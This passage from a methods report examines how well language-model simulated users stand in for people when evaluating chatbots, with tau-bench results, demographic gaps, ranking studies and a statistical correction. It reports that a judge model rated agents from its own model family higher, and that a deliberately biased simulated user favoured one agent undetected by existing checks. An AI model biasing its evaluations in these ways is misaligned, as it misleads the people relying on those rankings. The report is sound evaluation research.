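Every model under test talks to the same simulated user, with the same goal, facts and style. The simulated user has no memory of earlier conversations, so the tester can send it to one model and then another without any carry-over. The conversations still diverge, as they do with people, so a single pair of simulated chats is weak evidence, though it is much cheaper to repeat than a pair with human testers.

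When a language model plays the user, the tester measures the difference between two chatbots' scores in conversations with the model instead of with human users. That difference can change if the model behaves differently from human users.

### Tau-bench

Tau-bench, a widely used test of this kind, has a simulated customer talk to a customer service agent, meaning a language model that can look up and change records as well as write messages. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes tau-bench's 165 tasks: 115 from an online shop, such as returning an order, and 50 from an airline, such as changing a booking.

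The customer's instructions contain the request and its details. The agent has a database, tools for changing it and a company policy to follow. A program counts the task as completed if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer all the required information. Researchers can therefore have a person play the customer without changing the agent, the tasks or the scoring.

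### User profiles in SimulatorArena

The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from tutoring and writing. Dou and colleagues collected their 909 conversations between people and nine models to test simulated users against them. For each one, a language model played the user, working on the same mathematics problem or document, and GPT-4o rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. They averaged these ratings within 27 groups (each of the nine models at three levels of difficulty, or with three kinds of document) and compared the averages with people's ratings.

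The plain simulated user reasoned before each message but had no information about the habits of the person it replaced. Its messages to the tutor averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people. Other versions had a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the original human conversation. Depending on the version, the profile covered what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification.

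With the best profile, the rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, under 3 per cent of the cost of one with a person. Some of the remaining disagreement came from GPT-4o's ratings, because even when GPT-4o rated conversations that people had held, the correlations were 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing.

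The researchers tried several profiles on the same conversations and chose the best for each task, so the results would probably be somewhat lower on new conversations. For writing, giving the plain simulated user only instructions on message length worked as well as giving it the full profile.

A profile may also reflect the chatbot's behaviour. If a poor tutor annoyed a student, GPT-4o could record the annoyance as part of the student's style, and the simulated student would then be annoyed with the same tutor. This would raise the correlation even if the simulated student couldn't recognise poor tutoring. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, including this one, in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*.

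### Changing the model that plays the customer

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent in tau-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent's success rate therefore varied by almost nine percentage points. Each figure is an average of three runs. The largest difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is the largest of six possible differences.

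The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. They used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and each person did four. To set the levels, they had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, so a task's simulated success rate was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. They measured the mismatch with people as

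calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

The agent's average success rate was 45.2 per cent with American participants, close to the simulated average of 50 per cent, but the gaps were larger at individual levels of simulated success. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks that simulated customers had never completed, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks that simulated customers had completed 60 per cent of the time. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

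Some of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If simulated customers complete a task 20 per cent of the time, they have a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, so new simulated conversations would probably also have scored above zero on the "0 per cent" tasks.

This can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. For White speakers of Standard American English, the agent's success rate was 50.6 per cent and the calibration error was 11.7 points. For Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4 per cent and the error was 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success rates for young adults in the other three countries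 did not differ significantly.

Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49 per cent of the simulated failures but in only 24 per cent of the human ones, where the customer alone was usually to blame. An agent that is good at noticing customers' mistakes may therefore benefit less from that skill in a simulated test.

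### How closely simulated customers resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent and three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

They measured likeness on an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores:

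- communication style
- the amount and timing of information
- requests for clarification
- reactions to errors
- the agent's success rate, compared at different levels of difficulty
- ratings of the agent after the conversation.

For each habit that contributes to the first four scores, they compared its frequency in the model, M, with its frequency in people, H:

likeness = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

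GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people used them in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a likeness of 48. Equal rates would give a likeness of 100.

The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The gap was widest for communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. About 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish the task, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and needed three.

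Such customers are easier to serve than people. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) made simulated customers more difficult by giving them six personalities, including impatient, anxious and distracted ones, and the average success rate of 12 versions of an agent fell from 47 to 27 per cent.

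Making a simulated customer more realistic through instructions alone is hard. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the 6 per cent for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

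Training language models to play users or imitate people has had mixed results. Four such models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

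Simulated users look more promising when they are trained on human conversations about the same kind of task. Chang and colleagues trained one on people's conversations about 237 of their multiple-choice questions and tested it on the other 159. Before training, it didn't make the mistakes people make, and it got far too many questions right every time. Training brought its results closer to people's.

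The likeness index doesn't show whether a simulated customer would rank agents correctly. It includes habits that could affect an agent a lot, such as when a customer gives an order number, and others that probably have little effect, such as using dashes. Some tau-bench tasks are also faulty. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reused 483 of the 495 human conversations, leaving out those for tasks that are no longer in the test's successor.

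### Simulated patients

The medical study described earlier found even less agreement between simulated and real users. After the trial with people, Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in the same ten scenarios with the same three chatbots. They told the model that it had no medical knowledge, had to use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, 300 in total.

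| | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients also varied much less than people given the same scenario and chatbot. For 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never.

The researchers then tested whether the simulated results predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. If the two matched perfectly, people would score ten points higher wherever simulated patients did, a slope of 1. For the level of care, the slopes for the three chatbots were 0.20, 0.31 and 0.33. For relevant conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results had no predictive value. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, the margins of error are wide, at 0.25 to 0.51 either way. The low slopes for the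 level of care may also be partly due to the extreme simulated scores.

These slopes describe differences between scenarios, not between chatbots. Tests with a simulated patient could be wrong about which scenarios are difficult and still identify the best chatbot, if the errors affected all the chatbots equally.

### When the errors cancel

Let b be the bias for a model, meaning its score with simulated users minus its score with people. Then

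V(A, û) − V(B, û) = V(A, u) − V(B, u) + (b_A − b_B)

or, in words, the estimated gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two biases. If simulated users add ten points to every model's success rate, the rates are wrong but the comparison is right. If they add 14 points for A and ten for B, A's lead is four points too large.

In the boiler example, the biases are unequal. With real tenants, half of them careful and half in a hurry, A averages 7 and B averages 6. Now suppose every simulated tenant is careful and volunteers all the facts, so A's questions are no longer needed. Both models then score 8. The bias is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the estimated gap is 1 + (1 − 2) = 0.

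The simulated test can also reverse the ranking. If B's letters scored 8.5 when it had all the facts, B would win the simulated test by half a point. With real tenants, B would average only 6.25 and A would still be ahead. More simulated conversations would reduce the random error in both averages but leave the biases unchanged.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers tend to give more information at the start than people do, so tests that use them are especially likely to underrate a model that asks good questions.

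Bias can also come from the model that rates the conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues compared ratings by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher ratings, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for agents based on Claude models. Dou and colleagues found no such favouritism among the five models they considered as raters. Tau-bench's database check avoids this problem, though the simulated customer could still behave differently with different agents.

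### Do simulated users rank models correctly?

Most of these studies can't answer this question, because they tested only one agent with people. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o and acknowledge this as a limitation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated customers. The ranking of the simulated customers stayed much the same, but the repeat did not test the ranking of the agents. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also uses only one chatbot, GPT-4o mini, to compare seven ways of simulating a user. Chang and colleagues included two models and Bean and colleagues three, too few for a useful test of a ranking.

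Dou and colleagues also averaged all the ratings for each of the nine models in SimulatorArena and compared the order of these averages with the order from people's ratings. This is a more direct test than the correlations of 0.77 and 0.70, because those compare 27 groups and partly reflect differences between easy and hard tasks.

| Simulated user | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.97 | 0.22 |
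| With the profile chosen for the task | 0.88 | 0.37 |

In tutoring, even without a profile, the simulated user ranked the models almost exactly as people did, and adding a profile did not improve the match. In writing, neither version matched people's rankings well. These results are uncertain because they cover only nine models. For the versions with profiles, the approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.53 to 0.97 in tutoring and −0.39 to 0.83 in writing.

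The simulated users' poor result in writing is partly due to the human ratings, which were too close to rank seven of the nine models reliably. When the comparison also took account of the distances between scores, the version with the full profile had a correlation of 0.93, mainly because both people and simulated users gave the two Phi-3 models low scores. Simulated users could therefore pick out the weak models in both tasks, but the writing data don't show whether they could rank the good ones.

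*GAUGE* has many more agents but no human users. Bodhwani and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the customer for 25 agents, many of them the same model at two settings. Claude Opus 4.8 then rated the conversations, and its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by task success. With GPT-5.4 as the customer, the correlation was 0.93. This supports using a language model as the judge, but the task success came from the same simulated conversations as the ratings, so a simulated customer that favoured one agent could make both rankings wrong in the same way.

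The judge was also much less reliable when comparing agents with similar success rates. It preferred the less successful agent in 31 per cent of pairs that differed by less than ten percentage points, compared with under 1 per cent of the other pairs.

In TurnFlow, replacing the model that plays the user changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4 per cent on 100 scenarios. In the full test of nine models, the best two were less than one point apart, and those in third to seventh place were within about three points of each other. Replacing the model that plays the user could therefore change the order of these close competitors, though it would matter little between the best model and the worst.

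Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who work for Arena, the company behind the leaderboard described earlier, deliberately biased a simulated user by telling it to excuse one agent's mistakes and give that agent warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks. The researchers then applied four existing sets of measures for checking simulated users, including SimulatorArena's. None detected the favouritism, and some of the overall scores rose when a simulated user accepted broken work.

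They also compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and other projects. The simulated user from SimulatorArena ranked the agents most like the reference ranking. Another, which the researchers designed, reproduced people's behaviour better and kept more closely to each person's goals and constraints. A tester who wants to rank models therefore has to check the ranking itself, as well as how human the messages look.

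### Correcting simulated chats with human ones

A tester can estimate the bias for each model by having people do some of the same tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, uses the human results to correct the simulated ones.

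Suppose simulated users alone do N tasks, while both simulated users and people do another n tasks. Let s be a simulated score and h a human score. The corrected score for a model is

(average of s over the N tasks) + (average of h − s over the n tasks)

The second average estimates how far the simulated scores are from the human ones and in which direction. If the tester draws both sets of tasks at random from the same population, the corrected score is unbiased, no matter how unrealistic the simulated user is.

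In this invented example, simulated users do 1,000 tasks with each model. On a further 100 tasks, each model also talks to people.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, 1,000 tasks | 78% | 80% |
| Simulated users, 100 shared tasks | 77% | 81% |
| People, 100 shared tasks | 66% | 60% |
| Correction | −11 points | −21 points |
| Corrected score | 67% | 59% |

With simulated users, B leads A by two points, but after the correction A leads by eight. The correction is larger for B because the simulated users' results differed more from people's results with B than with A.

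How much the simulated chats help depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and human scores on the same task. If both vary equally, with variance σ², and N is very large, the variance of a corrected score is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With people alone, the variance would be σ²/n, so the correction makes the result more precise only if ρ is above 0.5. In the example, if ρ is 0.8, the margin of error on the eight-point lead is about nine points either way. If ρ is 0.4, the margin is about 14 points, slightly worse than the 13 points from the human results alone.

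A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, since Dou and colleagues found correlations of about 0.40 for single conversations in both tutoring and writing when the simulated users had the profile chosen for the task. These figures combine data from nine models, so the correlation for any one model may be lower.

The tester can avoid this loss of precision by giving the simulated scores less weight, multiplying s by a number λ between 0 and 1 in both averages. The result stays unbiased, and setting λ = 0 leaves only the human scores. With the best choice of λ, the variance falls to about σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. If ρ is 0.4, this reduces the number of human conversations needed by at most 16 per cent. Averaging several simulated chats for each task could reduce the number further, because it removes some of the chance variation in s.

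The correction applies only to the models and the kinds of people from which the tester estimated it. A correction estimated from speakers of Standard American English might be wrong for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a new model needs its own human conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues tried a different correction, which weighted each simulated personality to match human ratings. It raised the correlation with task success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they used to fit it, but the correlation fell to 0.68 on personalities they left out.
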